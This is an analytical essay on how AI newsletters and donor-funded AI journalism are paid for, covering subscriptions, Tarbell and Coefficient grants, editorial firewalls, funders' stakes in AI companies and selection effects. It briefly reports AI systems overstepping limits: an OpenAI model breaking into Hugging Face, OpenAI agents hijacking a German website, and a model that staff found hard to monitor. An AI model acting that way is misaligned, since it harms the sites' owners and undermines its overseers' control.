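With its paywall and staff of three, Platformer is closer to a conventional newsroom. Paying three people $100,000 each would take about 3,450 readers at $100, which fits the "thousands" Newton reported in 2022. He has since moved from Substack to Ghost, publishing software that charges a flat fee instead of a share of the income. A writer with $460,000 in subscriptions saves $46,000 in commission by leaving Substack but loses its recommendations, which, judging by Lee's survey, can be quite valuable to a newsletter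 that is still growing.

In 2026, Newton moved Platformer away from analysis and lists of links and towards original reporting. This makes commercial sense because readers have less reason to pay for a list of links than they did in 2020. Mowshowitz surveys the week's AI news for free, Transformer sends out a free digest, and a chatbot can summarise the day's headlines. But readers can't get a new fact anywhere until somebody reports it. Reporting does take longer, and it sometimes produces nothing.

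Mowshowitz, by contrast, makes everything in Don't Worry About the Vase free, so paying readers get nothing extra. There seem to be no public figures for what he earns from them or from his consulting. Presumably a smaller share of his readers pay than would with a paywall, though his posts can reach more people. Those who do pay are supporting Mowshowitz rather than buying access, which may make them more loyal.

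AI as Normal Technology, the best-known sceptical newsletter of the group, is supported by Narayanan and Kapoor's Princeton posts, but it helps bring readers to Lee's Understanding AI, which charges. It has sent Lee thousands of sign-ups and supplied an article on software engineers that appeared in his newsletter's June 2026 archive. A comparison of these four titles can't separate scepticism from funding, because the sceptics are also the ones with university salaries. A better comparison would add a sceptic who lives on subscriptions and publishes the accounts.

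### What subscriptions do to the work

A common complaint about subscription newsletters is that they have to publish too often. A commenter on Lee's post about advertising described constant pressure to publish, because subscribers who hear nothing start to wonder what they are paying for. Mowshowitz's output fits this description, although he has no paywall to justify. Lee publishes more slowly. In 2023 he promised about one article a week, and the archive for June and July 2026 lists only six reported articles by him and Williams, apart from announcements and the borrowed piece. His audience still grew by half between March and August. Subscribers may accept a slower pace from a writer who promised it at the start.

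Subscribers also tend to pay for a particular person. One endorsement on the home page of Understanding AI praises Lee's "fiercely unique voice". Readers who pay for Lee may not want to read someone else, which makes it hard for a newsletter to grow beyond its founder. When Williams arrived, Lee invited readers to book video calls with Williams, and they took every slot. Williams particularly wanted to hear from teachers and lecturers, because he expected to cover education. Few newspaper reporters start a job by talking to subscribers one at a time, and doing so probably gives readers more influence over what the reporter notices. The two writers later held a drinks evening in Washington.

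Scoops create a different problem, which donor-funded publications don't face. A reporter who discovers that an AI company has broken a safety promise can give the story to subscribers first, to reward them for paying, or publish it free, so that it has more effect. If the story is important, other outlets will repeat the main facts within hours, so subscribers are paying for early access and the details. The paywall matters more for a long investigation, because other outlets may repeat the headline and leave out the evidence.

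The most serious criticism of reader funding is audience capture, in which a writer drifts towards what paying readers want to hear. This is plausible because readers who like an article share it and pay, those who dislike it cancel, and the writer sees the results on a dashboard the same day. A writer could change over several years without ever deciding to please readers. A commenter on Lee's post thought paywalls made this worse, because a small core of subscribers ends up reading, commenting and confirming one another's views.

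Any one article probably puts little financial pressure on the writer. If an unpopular article led 5% of the paying readers in the earlier example to cancel, the writer would lose 28 people and about $2,400 a year, which is small compared with the loss of a grant. The danger is that these losses accumulate, since a writer whose articles drive away 5% of paying readers every month has to replace nearly half of them in a year.

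There is very little direct evidence that audience capture has changed coverage of frontier AI. The most useful evidence available is Lee's reader survey. His readers most wanted articles about large language models, followed by technical explanations, industry analysis and AI infrastructure, and had fairly low interest in self-driving cars, robotics and semiconductors. Lee told them he was "not going to give too much weight to reader preferences here" and announced a series on robots. This was only a statement of intent, and he was also trying to impress advertisers. But he made it publicly, even though covering an unpopular subject risks losing readers.

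Lee's survey covered subjects, but audience capture is mainly a worry about conclusions, which his results don't address. A writer can ignore readers who are bored by robots and still be reluctant to tell them that their view of AI is wrong. Lee said he liked having engineers among his readers because they complain when he gets technical details wrong. An audience of experts can push a writer towards accuracy, at least on points they can check.

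The "likes" under articles in the Understanding AI archive give a rough idea of what readers prefer. By early August 2026, an article about an OpenAI model beating top human programmers had 146 likes. An article about an OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had 34, and one on the US government's informal licensing of new models had 22. If Lee wrote to get likes, he would favour stories about what AI can do over stories about danger and policy. This is weak evidence against the assumption that frightening readers is always the best way to please them, because it covers only three articles, the one about the break-in had been online for less time than the other two, and articles behind the paywall probably collect fewer likes because fewer people can read them.

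Changes in a writer's subject are also poor evidence of capture, because the news changes too. Newton recalls in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that he and Kevin Roose, then a New York Times reporter, pitched their podcast Hard Fork in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the show began in autumn 2022, and AI became their main subject. Someone who knew only that the audience grew as the hosts talked more about AI might conclude that the audience had captured them, but almost every technology reporter turned to AI too.

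A proper test of audience capture would compare how writers' conclusions changed after they began charging with how they changed among writers who stayed free over the same period. It would also have to account for readers mostly subscribing to people they already agree with. Until somebody does this, audience capture in AI newsletters remains a reasonable conjecture. Writers would find it awkward to become less worried if their subscribers expect a catastrophe, or to be impressed by AI if their subscribers expect the boom to collapse.

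Advertising might reduce the problem a little. When some of the money depends on total readership, the writer relies less on the core of paying subscribers and has a reason to keep casual readers interested. But advertising also brings in the sponsor's influence. A sponsor that pays to support robotics coverage makes it easier to publish articles on robotics whether or not readers want them. Lee's rules bar the sponsor from suggesting the story or reading it in advance, but a small newsroom can still notice which subjects bring in sponsorship.

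### A grant-paid reporter at a subscription newsletter

Grants reach newsletters otherwise funded by readers mainly through Tarbell's fellowship. Fellows take a three-month remote course in AI and journalism, then begin nine-month placements, mostly in large newsrooms. The partners listed on the Tarbell Center's website also include Newcomer, a subscription newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, so Lee's newsletter isn't the only small publication to have joined the fellowship.

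A free reporter is worth a lot to a publisher of that size. If Tarbell paid Williams at a rate of $70,000 a year, the top of the range it was planning in 2025, his nine months came to $52,500. Lee would have needed about 600 more readers paying $100 a year to cover that himself. Hiring a second reporter is also risky, because a newsletter has to pay the salary before it knows whether readers will pay for the extra articles. The fellowship let Lee find that out while Tarbell paid the salary.

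The experiment apparently worked, because subscriptions took over the cost when the nine months would have ended. Williams still credits Tarbell's support in his profile, but the profile may be out of date, or Tarbell may still pay part of his salary (it can extend a fellowship by a year). Lee began looking for advertisers within a month of telling readers that they were paying for Williams, so their subscriptions may not have comfortably covered two salaries.

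It is harder to say what Tarbell's donors got in return. In his note welcoming Williams to Understanding AI, Lee wrote that he didn't expect existential risk to be a major focus of the new reporter's work. Most of Williams's articles that summer were about what AI systems could do in areas such as mathematics and programming, though one examined how Anthropic decides which questions are too dangerous for its model to answer. Understanding AI was therefore an unlikely choice if the donors wanted alarming articles. They did help train a reporter who now has a job covering AI and who came to journalism from the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which teaches people to do AI safety research. The grant may affect the field long after it ends, and a list of current funders wouldn't show that effect.

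### Asterisk's fellowship for bloggers

Asterisk, which is funded almost entirely by donors, has used some of their money to train new independent writers. Its 2025 funding proposal, *Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship*, describes a course for people who know an AI subject well but don't feel comfortable writing in public. Each fellow would write three blog posts, get help from the magazine's editors, and meet with other fellows twice a week, once as a whole group and once in a smaller group to criticise each other's drafts. The first mentors included Scott Alexander, one of the best-known bloggers on AI, and Jordan Schneider, who writes about China and technology.

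The budget was $70,000, with $40,000 for a contractor to develop and run the ten-week programme and $30,000 for stipends. The total is less than Tarbell now offers a single junior fellow for a year. The stipends were meant to keep people committed and were too small to live on for long. Austin Chen of Manifund pledged $10,000 towards the programme.

Asterisk's editors thought that much of the writing about AI was shallow or insular, and they wanted more writers who "take the potential of transformative AI seriously" and can explain it to people outside the field. They also wanted to train writers whom AI policy organisations could hire, because these organisations had asked Asterisk for recommendations and the editors usually had nobody to suggest. A graduate of the course might start a paid Substack, work for an advocacy group, or do both. In a survey of the field, the Substack would count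 as reader-funded and the advocacy work as employer-funded, although the same donors had paid for the training.

In the proposal, Asterisk's editors are unusually frank about the risk of depending on one donor. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the magazine's programmes and was still doing so. The editors sought other contributors so that the magazine and its fellows wouldn't be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective". Appealing for money on Manifund was a sensible way to find other donors, but it was less likely to bring in other perspectives, since people who look for AI projects to support there probably share many of Open Philanthropy's concerns.

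### Tarbell's $10 million fund

In October 2026, Tarbell began offering much larger sums. It plans to give at least $10 million to newsrooms, new media ventures and series about AI by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). A year earlier, it had hoped to give newsrooms $500,000 in 2026. At $100,000 a salary, $10 million would pay 100 reporters for a year, and Tarbell's staff had estimated that only a few dozen people were covering AI full-time. Some of the money will go on production, travel and editors, so it will pay for fewer reporters than that. Even so, Tarbell, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, could soon be paying for a noticeable share of all reporting on AI.

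The first grant was $480,000 for Machine Gods, a podcast by Newton and Roose. NPR, the American public radio network, received $250,000 for its Power and Influence team to expand coverage of how AI affects politics and money, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026), which broke the news, called Tarbell "close to the AI safety movement".

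Machine Gods replaced Hard Fork, which Newton and Roose made at the New York Times. It is a twice-weekly video show that is free to watch or hear. NPR (2026) called it a "major programming acquisition" and plans to put it on its member stations in early 2027. NPR also described the show as the hosts' own venture, so the $480,000 probably went to their business rather than to the network, which had its own grant. Kelly McBride, the public editor who examines NPR's journalism on behalf of its audience, wrote a column about the arrangement in November, *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026).

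Newton would have needed about 5,500 more subscribers at $100 a year to raise the same amount on Substack's terms. None of the grant pays for Platformer, so the newsletter is as reader-funded as before. But donors can help a reader-funded newsletter without giving it money. Newton's podcast, a large project supported by the grant, may well bring Platformer paying subscribers. If NPR's audience added 10,000 people to a mailing list like the one in the worked example, they would bring in about $43,500 a year in subscriptions.

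Newton also sits on the panel that judges applications for some of Tarbell's grants, though nothing suggests that he had a say in his own. Separately from Platformer's funding, he has a personal tie to the industry through his fiancé, who works at Anthropic. Newton discloses this at the top of columns that mention AI. Anyone trying to work out whether funding shaped a Platformer article about Anthropic would have to consider the subscribers, the advertiser in the free edition, the Tarbell grant and the fiancé, and would have no obvious way to separate their effects.

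Roush reports that grantees make all editorial decisions. The fund's priorities include AI companies' conduct, lobbying and campaign money, policy in the US, UK and EU, AI in China, effects on jobs, and "foundational explainers and analysis". Subscription newsletters already sell several of these. A well-funded free series of explainers would be good for readers, but it would compete with Lee, who has spent more than three years persuading people to pay for explainers. Tarbell could avoid this by funding only long investigations, or by giving money to the newsletters themselves. New media ventures can apply in the current round, which closes on 11 December 2026, and a writer with 11,000 subscribers and $48,000 a year has good reason to do so.

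## Rules meant to keep funders out of editorial decisions

A publication that takes grants usually promises its readers an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in which stories run or in their conclusions. But a funder can influence a publication by ordering or vetoing a story, choosing whom to fund, or refusing to renew a grant. Staff may also avoid a subject because they expect the funder to dislike it.

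An editorial firewall works best against orders and vetoes, because someone at the funder has to contact the newsroom to issue them. If a programme officer called to complain about a draft, the editor could cite the rule and refuse to discuss it. The rule can't affect the choice of grantee, which the funder often makes before the newsroom exists.

These rules also do little about renewal. A funder can promise not to read articles before publication, but its staff would probably have to read them afterwards to decide whether a magazine deserves another grant. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) gives an example from the general press. In Tofel's view, Google was generous to newsrooms until it noticed too little gratitude and growing support for regulation, especially in Canada, and then largely withdrew. No newsroom's policy could have prevented that withdrawal.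 Tofel knows donors well from running the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, but he is judging Google's motives from outside.

A firewall between funders and editors can't protect a story that a reporter never proposes for fear of upsetting a funder. It may reduce such self-censorship a little, since a reporter may feel safer proposing the story if the editor has publicly promised independence.

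### Transformer's policy

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states that funders don't choose stories and "do not review or influence the content, conclusions, or framing". Transformer claims the same independence from Tarbell, its publisher. This matters because Tarbell raises the money and could in principle pass on a donor's wishes. The policy lists its last update as September 2025, but it calls the main funder Coefficient Giving, a name Open Philanthropy adopted two months later.

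Transformer doesn't show drafts to the people it quotes either, although it may check facts with them. People at Coefficient can be sources as well as funders, so without this rule they might still see an article in advance. Writers who work for a funder or a company may show drafts to their employer. When Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he showed his blog post about the move to the communications staff of both before publishing it. He told readers this in the post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and said he was speaking only for himself.

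Transformer also promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works there. Its March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* was a hard test of this promise, because Coefficient was likely to receive some of the employees' money. The article disclosed that Coefficient was Transformer's primary funder, but not where it first mentioned Coefficient. It also disclosed that one of the people it discussed had donated to Tarbell. It initially omitted a donation to Tarbell by Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to rich donors, and Transformer added that disclosure on 12 March.

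The same article reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". It also discussed the danger that one group of donors would make AI safety research too uniform. A funder with a veto might well have removed both passages. This is only one article, and Elmore had already made her accusation publicly, but it is better evidence of independence than a statement in a policy.

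The article was about where Anthropic fortunes might go, but it didn't mention that Moskovitz, Coefficient's biggest funder, had been an early investor in Anthropic. It also discussed effective altruism at length without mentioning that Transformer's editor, Hashim, used to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Readers had good reason to want both facts, but the policy doesn't clearly require either disclosure, because it covers who funds Transformer but not what those funders own or where staff used to work.

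Transformer currently accepts no advertising or sponsorship, and it says it would never take money from a company to write about it. This means an AI company can't punish it by cancelling an advertisement, but it also makes Transformer even more dependent on donors.

Transformer's staff can't own any shares in individual companies it covers, bet on their prices or own funds that specialise in AI. They can own broad index funds, which is reasonable because one article is unlikely to move the whole market. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about a possible conflict, and the editor decides whether to tell readers. None of these rules apply to donors, so a donor could own billions of dollars' worth of shares in an AI company.

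Transformer doesn't let reporters with a serious conflict of interest, such as a spouse at an AI company, cover that company directly. They may still write about the rest of the industry, with a disclosure. Platformer is less strict, since Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic but continues to write about AI. Platformer has a staff of three, and its readers subscribe largely for Newton, its founder, so it would have trouble assigning coverage of such an important company to someone else.

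Transformer doesn't disclose friendships. Requiring disclosure would be difficult because reporters make friends among the people they write about, and naming them might expose a confidential source. But friendships matter more in this field than in most. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", and several of Transformer's likely sources and donors belong to the same community. A reporter who went easy on a friend there would not break the policy. Transformer could ask staff to tell their editor privately about close friendships with people they cover, as it already asks freelancers to do with conflicts in general.

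The editor is also responsible for enforcing the rules. Readers have to send complaints to Hashim, whereas NPR's audience can go to its public editor.

### Shorter policies and a common standard

Asterisk addresses funders' influence in one sentence on its website, where the editors say they "enjoy full editorial independence" and disclose their relationship with funders in any story that may mention them. This promise is slightly broader than Transformer's because it covers even a passing mention of a funder. But the page has no rules on shares, spouses, gifts or who may read a draft. Those gaps matter because the magazine relies on outside writers, some of whom probably work in the field they write about.

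Reader-funded newsletters face different conflicts of interest. Lee's advertising rules keep sponsors out of Understanding AI's stories, and Platformer publishes an ethics policy. Neither needs much of a firewall against subscribers, since no single reader pays enough to make demands. Audience capture is the greater danger, and a rule could hardly prevent it because writers notice when people cancel.

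The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association that had 450 member newsrooms according to the Columbia Journalism Review, has a standard that members can copy into their own policies. AJI, the nonprofit behind the Washington news site NOTUS, uses it, as does Proof News, a small investigative newsroom that reports on technology. Newsrooms that adopt the standard keep full authority over what they publish and maintain a firewall between coverage and "sources of all revenue". They may take money to cover a particular topic, but give the donor no right to review the work. Mountain State Spotlight, a newsroom in West Virginia, also promises in its *Editorial Independence Policy* that donors' support won't affect its news judgements.

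Transformer's policy meets the main points of this standard and covers personal conflicts in more detail. Asterisk's sentence probably has the same intent, but it doesn't explicitly bar donors from seeing drafts.

Some newsrooms go further on disclosure. The *Editorial Independence Policy* of Filter, a magazine about drug policy, requires a label on every article paid for by a grant restricted to a particular subject. Filter's publisher also names everyone who gives $500 or more in a year, except private individuals who insist on anonymity. Similar labels would help readers of Tarbell-funded series in other newsrooms, but would make little difference at Transformer, where Tarbell funds nearly everything.

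### Asterisk's board

The board of Filter's publisher adopted its policy, so at least one body above the editors had agreed to it. Asterisk's publisher had a much weaker governance structure in 2024. Its tax filing for that year, on Siviq, lists one voting member of the governing body and no independent members. The only director named is Clara Collier, who edits the magazine and was also the publisher's chief executive, chief financial officer and secretary.

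Obelus told the tax authorities that it had made all material decisions informally and hadn't consistently kept written records of them. It had a conflict-of-interest policy, but reported that it didn't regularly monitor compliance or require people to declare their interests each year. No independent accountant audited its accounts, and Collier reviewed the tax form herself.

None of this suggests that a donor interfered. The arrangement protected the magazine in one respect: no donor sat on the board, so none could vote to dismiss the editor. The arrangement may also be fairly normal for a nonprofit in its first year with two employees.

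A firewall between funders and editorial decisions usually depends on different people doing different jobs. A publisher deals with donors, an editor chooses the stories, and a board can settle disputes between them. At Obelus in 2024, Collier was responsible for both the magazine and its finances, so the separation depended on her judgement. She would have had no independent directors to support her if a funder had put pressure on her. No other director could have objected if she had softened an article to protect a grant, and there might have been no record to check later.

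Asterisk now has a publisher, Nadia Asparouhova, who handles enquiries about major gifts. This is useful because Collier doesn't have to be the one who asks donors for money. The magazine's staff list doesn't include a board, and as of June 2026 Siviq had no later filing, so it isn't clear whether Obelus has added directors. Appointing two or three independent directors and keeping minutes of any discussion of a large grant would cost little and make the promise of independence easier to believe.

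### Funders who own shares in AI companies

Even a well-run firewall doesn't cover what the donors own. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. According to a spokesman, Moskovitz and Tuna had transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

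The couple apparently no longer own that stake, but outsiders don't know who controls it or whether the nonprofit has sold any. It also isn't clear whether the money will eventually pay for Coefficient's grants. If it does, Asterisk and Transformer will have an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price, but they won't if it goes to, say, malaria charities unconnected to Coefficient. Naming the nonprofit would help settle this.

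Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and all its rivals should slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares, so his statement is evidence against the idea that he funds AI journalism to make money from Anthropic. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* page listed him as a board member and, with Tuna, one of the grantmaker's main funders.

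Coefficient has family ties to Anthropic too. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). He was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. When Smith asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Berger said he didn't think Coefficient had "the same personal stakes" as the other players. That may be true of its current staff, but a publication that Coefficient funds should still disclose these connections when it covers either company. Transformer did mention Karnofsky's marriage and his role at Open Philanthropy in its article on Anthropic's donors.

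Tarbell takes no corporate contributions from organisations directly involved in developing and deploying frontier AI, and doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees, according to a footnote in that Transformer article. The rule doesn't obviously cover investors. It's also unclear whether it covers money that an Anthropic employee gives to Coefficient and Coefficient then grants to Tarbell. Coefficient invites donors with more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. A strict reading would require Coefficient to keep the employee's money separate. As more of Coefficient's money comes from Anthropic's staff, Tarbell will need to decide whether its rule applies to the original donor or only to whoever sends the payment.

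Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX to support "the safe and responsible development of generative AI" (Omidyar Network, 2024). ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* put the cost at $1.5 million, or about $30 a share. The Ford Foundation committed $5 million at the same time, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together, the three bought less than 1% of what FTX was selling, so they can't have expected much control over the company.

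Omidyar Network, which had invested in a company the Guardian covers, paid for a Guardian series about AI and work. *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, a report from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, found that the Guardian disclosed the shares only after the series began, without giving the size of the purchase or saying whether Omidyar Network still held the stock. No sale seems to have been announced publicly, so it may still own the shares. The Guardian said that it had a strict firewall between its revenue and its journalists' decisions. That may well be true, but readers could judge how much the firewall mattered only once they knew about the investment. Omidyar Network also supports Proof News, but it isn't on the list of funders in Civic Tech Field Guide's Tarbell Center entry.

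### OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms

AI companies themselves also fund journalism. By Tofel's count, OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, through its own fund and through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Both intermediaries occasionally hire Tofel as a consultant. The total excludes several large one-off gifts. Google and Microsoft have given far less, and Anthropic had given nothing of this kind by October 2026.

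The sum is close to what Tarbell has received in recorded grants since 2022, but the money has a different purpose. OpenAI gives to many kinds of local and national newsrooms, and Tofel describes it as paying them to adopt AI products faster and more cleverly. Tarbell's donors mostly pay for reporting about AI. OpenAI's gifts therefore probably affect the specialist newsletters less than they affect general papers that cover the company among other subjects.

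Tofel thinks OpenAI sees the gifts as marketing, and perhaps as a way to weaken support for regulation and taxes. He points out that the company spent about as much trying to influence one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years. He has often seen editors stay independent of their funders and trusts them to do so, but he thinks larger gifts make it more tempting to cover the giver less critically. He wants newsrooms that take the money to spend more on investigating AI companies.

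He also wants them to name the company when its money comes through an intermediary. By the same logic, a newsroom with a reporter from Tarbell should tell readers about Coefficient Giving as well as Tarbell. Most readers have never heard of Tarbell, so they wouldn't learn much from its name alone.

Tofel generally opposes lists of unacceptable donors. He argues that if a newsroom refuses one donor's money, people may doubt whether it can cover that donor fairly and may assume it approves of the donors it accepts. This is a reasonable objection to Tarbell's ban on money from frontier AI companies. The ban still seems right for Tarbell, because investigating those companies is a large part of its purpose, and a gift from OpenAI would create a conflict of interest in almost everything Transformer publishes.

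He worries less about individuals who get rich from AI, because there will be many of them with different motives. That may be true for journalism as a whole, but it is less reassuring for Tarbell, which still gets most of its money from Coefficient.

Owners can have more influence than any of these donors. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that the Washington Post ran editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of data centres, often without clearly disclosing that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which operates many of them. The Pulitzer Center supports reporting on AI, so it has its own view about who should pay for this work.

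### The selection effect

Defenders of firewalls can cite accounts of how they work in practice. Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, said Coefficient was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company confirmed that Tarbell's fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. Max Tani, who wrote the Semafor article, found that the fellows had produced real scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of OpenAI or Anthropic.

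Several of these people have an interest in defending the arrangement. Tani's view of the fellows' work is harder to dismiss because he had doubts about the arrangement and advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. There is little evidence that donors dictate articles. Semafor also had a Tarbell fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani asked a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

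The best reply to the defence is that a donor who funds writers who already agree with them doesn't need to interfere. Suppose 20 people make a living by writing about AI, and six of them think it could cause a catastrophe. A donor then pays for ten more writers, all of whom already think so. Even if the firewall works perfectly, so that the donor never sees a draft, and nobody changes their mind, the share of writers who think AI could cause a catastrophe rises from 30% to 53%, and readers get a different mix of opinion.

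Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner. These are sensible criteria, but judgments of understanding may not be neutral. A selector who shares Tarbell's view that sceptical journalists mostly haven't studied the evidence could easily mistake a well-informed sceptic for someone who doesn't understand AI. Tarbell could test for this by asking outside experts who disagree about catastrophic risk to score the same anonymised applications. Newton and Lee, who have other sources of income, already help to judge its grants, but they may share Tarbell's opinions.

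Coefficient's choices start from a theory about AI. Carlsmith, who led the team that investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, recalls that an early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team was supposed to examine these hypotheses rather than assume them, and he is proud of the research. Still, a grantmaker that concluded they were probably right would naturally prefer publications that took them seriously.

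Transformer's editors say openly that they believe transformative AI could be close and could be dangerous, and that they cover AI "through that lens". They also invite other views and say that staff don't agree on everything. A writer who rejected the whole premise could probably publish an essay there, but would be unlikely to be chosen as editor.

At every publication, the people who provide the money choose whom to support. Newspaper owners hire editors they find congenial, and subscribers pay for writers they already like. This isn't dishonest, and a donor who thinks AI is dangerous has no obligation to pay people who disagree. But the choice matters more at donor-funded AI publications because one funder supplies so much of the money, and because a published promise of independence may lead readers to think the funding has had no effect.

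If a grant-funded editor changed their mind, it would be easier to tell whether funders pressure editors to agree with them or choose editors who already do. If the editor of Asterisk or Transformer decided that catastrophic risk was exaggerated and argued this in print for a year, and Coefficient still renewed the grant, that would be good evidence that it doesn't use renewals to enforce agreement. There doesn't seem to be a public example of this yet, perhaps because funders rarely choose editors who are likely to change their minds.

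## Whom the writers quote and rely on

A donor who never sees a draft can still affect it through the people the writer calls for comment. If the same donor funds a newsletter and many of the researchers who know its subject, its writers will probably quote those researchers often, even if nobody interferes. The effect is smaller when writers rely on public documents, which supply much of their information.

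In April 2026, Celia Ford of Transformer wrote about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Her main source was the model's 244-page system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and faults. Ford noticed that Anthropic called Mythos its "best-aligned model", meaning the one that best does what its makers intend, while also expecting it to pose the greatest alignment risk so far. She explained that a more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave. This is useful reporting, but Anthropic ran the tests and decided which results to publish, so even a careful reader of the card can't see what the company left out.

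Import AI relies mainly on research papers. In *Import AI 473*, Clark jokes that the newsletter "runs on arXiv, cappuccinos, and feedback from readers". ArXiv is the website where AI researchers post their papers.

Public records are harder for a company or campaign to control. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) used federal election filings to report that an industry-backed political fund, which had started with more than $100 million, received no new donations in the latest quarter. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted a new sentence in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In that sentence, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress.

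The writers also use interviews and leaks to learn what the documents leave out. In *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Hashim reported that British officials had told him at a launch event that the government's AI Security Institute would help a new investment fund assess companies. In September 2026, Ford reported that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned" about how hard the company's new model was to monitor. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cited Ford's report and one from Reuters, which had discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and that officials there had kept it quiet for weeks. Employees may well prefer to leak to an outlet as large as Reuters, so a small newsletter will often have to report the biggest leaks secondhand.

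### What each kind of funding makes easier

Grants mostly give writers time. Hashim told Filan that one of Tarbell's journalists in residence had previously covered cryptocurrency and used the residency to find sources and learn about AI. A writer who lives on subscriptions would have had to keep publishing during that time. Transformer's series on the 2028 election, released in December 2026, was free to read and included an exclusive poll and reporting by outside journalists.

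Writers can read system cards and share filings without a grant. Mowshowitz reads them for a living and depends on voluntary payments. Grants probably make the most difference to reporters who don't yet have an audience, and to work that is both slow and expensive.

Paying readers reward speed and exclusive news. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, charges $10 a month for a newsletter that everyone else can read a month later. Much of his material comes from his own use of the models, which helps him avoid depending on companies or researchers. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* combined news that OpenAI's second-in-command planned to step down with early users' opinions of its new model. Those users included the chief executive of the design company Figma and a Wharton professor. They are sensible people to ask whether a product is good, though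 they may know less about whether it is safe.

Access to researchers depends more on whom the writer knows. Tarbell introduces its fellows to experts during training so that the fellows can call them later, and Hashim has reported from The Curve, a conference for people who work on frontier AI, in *We're all behind The Curve*. He told Filan that people in the field had many good arguments they had never written down, such as the case for compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He tries to publish such arguments when he thinks they are good. This helps readers, who would otherwise never hear them, but it also gives the people he meets and agrees with a skilled advocate for their arguments.

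Policymakers also write for these publications. The issue that carried Hashim's report from The Curve listed an essay by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defending an AI bill he had sponsored. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim compared three bills in Congress, one of them by Representative Lori Trahan, and the same issue promoted an opinion article Trahan had written for the election series. Hashim called a rival bill the strongest of the three and Trahan's the least prescriptive, although a politician who is a subject, a source and a contributor in one week could expect gentle treatment.

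### Where reporters and researchers disagree

Filan's interview *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* gives the fullest account of why newsrooms cover AI research thinly. Hashim mainly blamed a lack of money. The AI reporters he spoke to had far more stories they wanted to write than they had time for. He also thought many capable people would do the work if somebody paid them, which is why most of Tarbell's programmes give out money.

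The other part of his explanation is a disagreement about what AI will become. At the workshop where Filan interviewed him in late 2024, researchers were discussing AI that could do nearly everything a person can. Some thought there was a small but real chance of it by the end of the following year. Most journalists, he said, doubted that it was possible at all. Filan had noticed that magazines would publish sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI but that political columnists never asked which presidential candidate would handle the danger better. Hashim replied that reporters treated the fear as an interesting odd belief. Filan compared this to profiling Christians who expect the end times without asking which candidate would bring the second coming sooner. (A column on roughly the subject he had in mind appeared a few days later.)

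Hashim wanted reporters to treat the researchers' forecasts as hypotheses and ask what would happen to the economy, politics and the climate if they were right. This seems reasonable, and newspapers already do something similar with wars and recessions that may never happen. A sceptic could answer that newsrooms have limited space, so every article about a hypothetical AI replaces one about an AI that people already use.

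Events since the interview have mostly favoured the researchers. In November 2026, Mowshowitz linked to a proof by Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for over a century. A reporter who dismissed all talk of very capable AI as marketing in 2024 would have been badly prepared for this. The proof doesn't show that the researchers are right about catastrophe, which reporters still have good reason to question.

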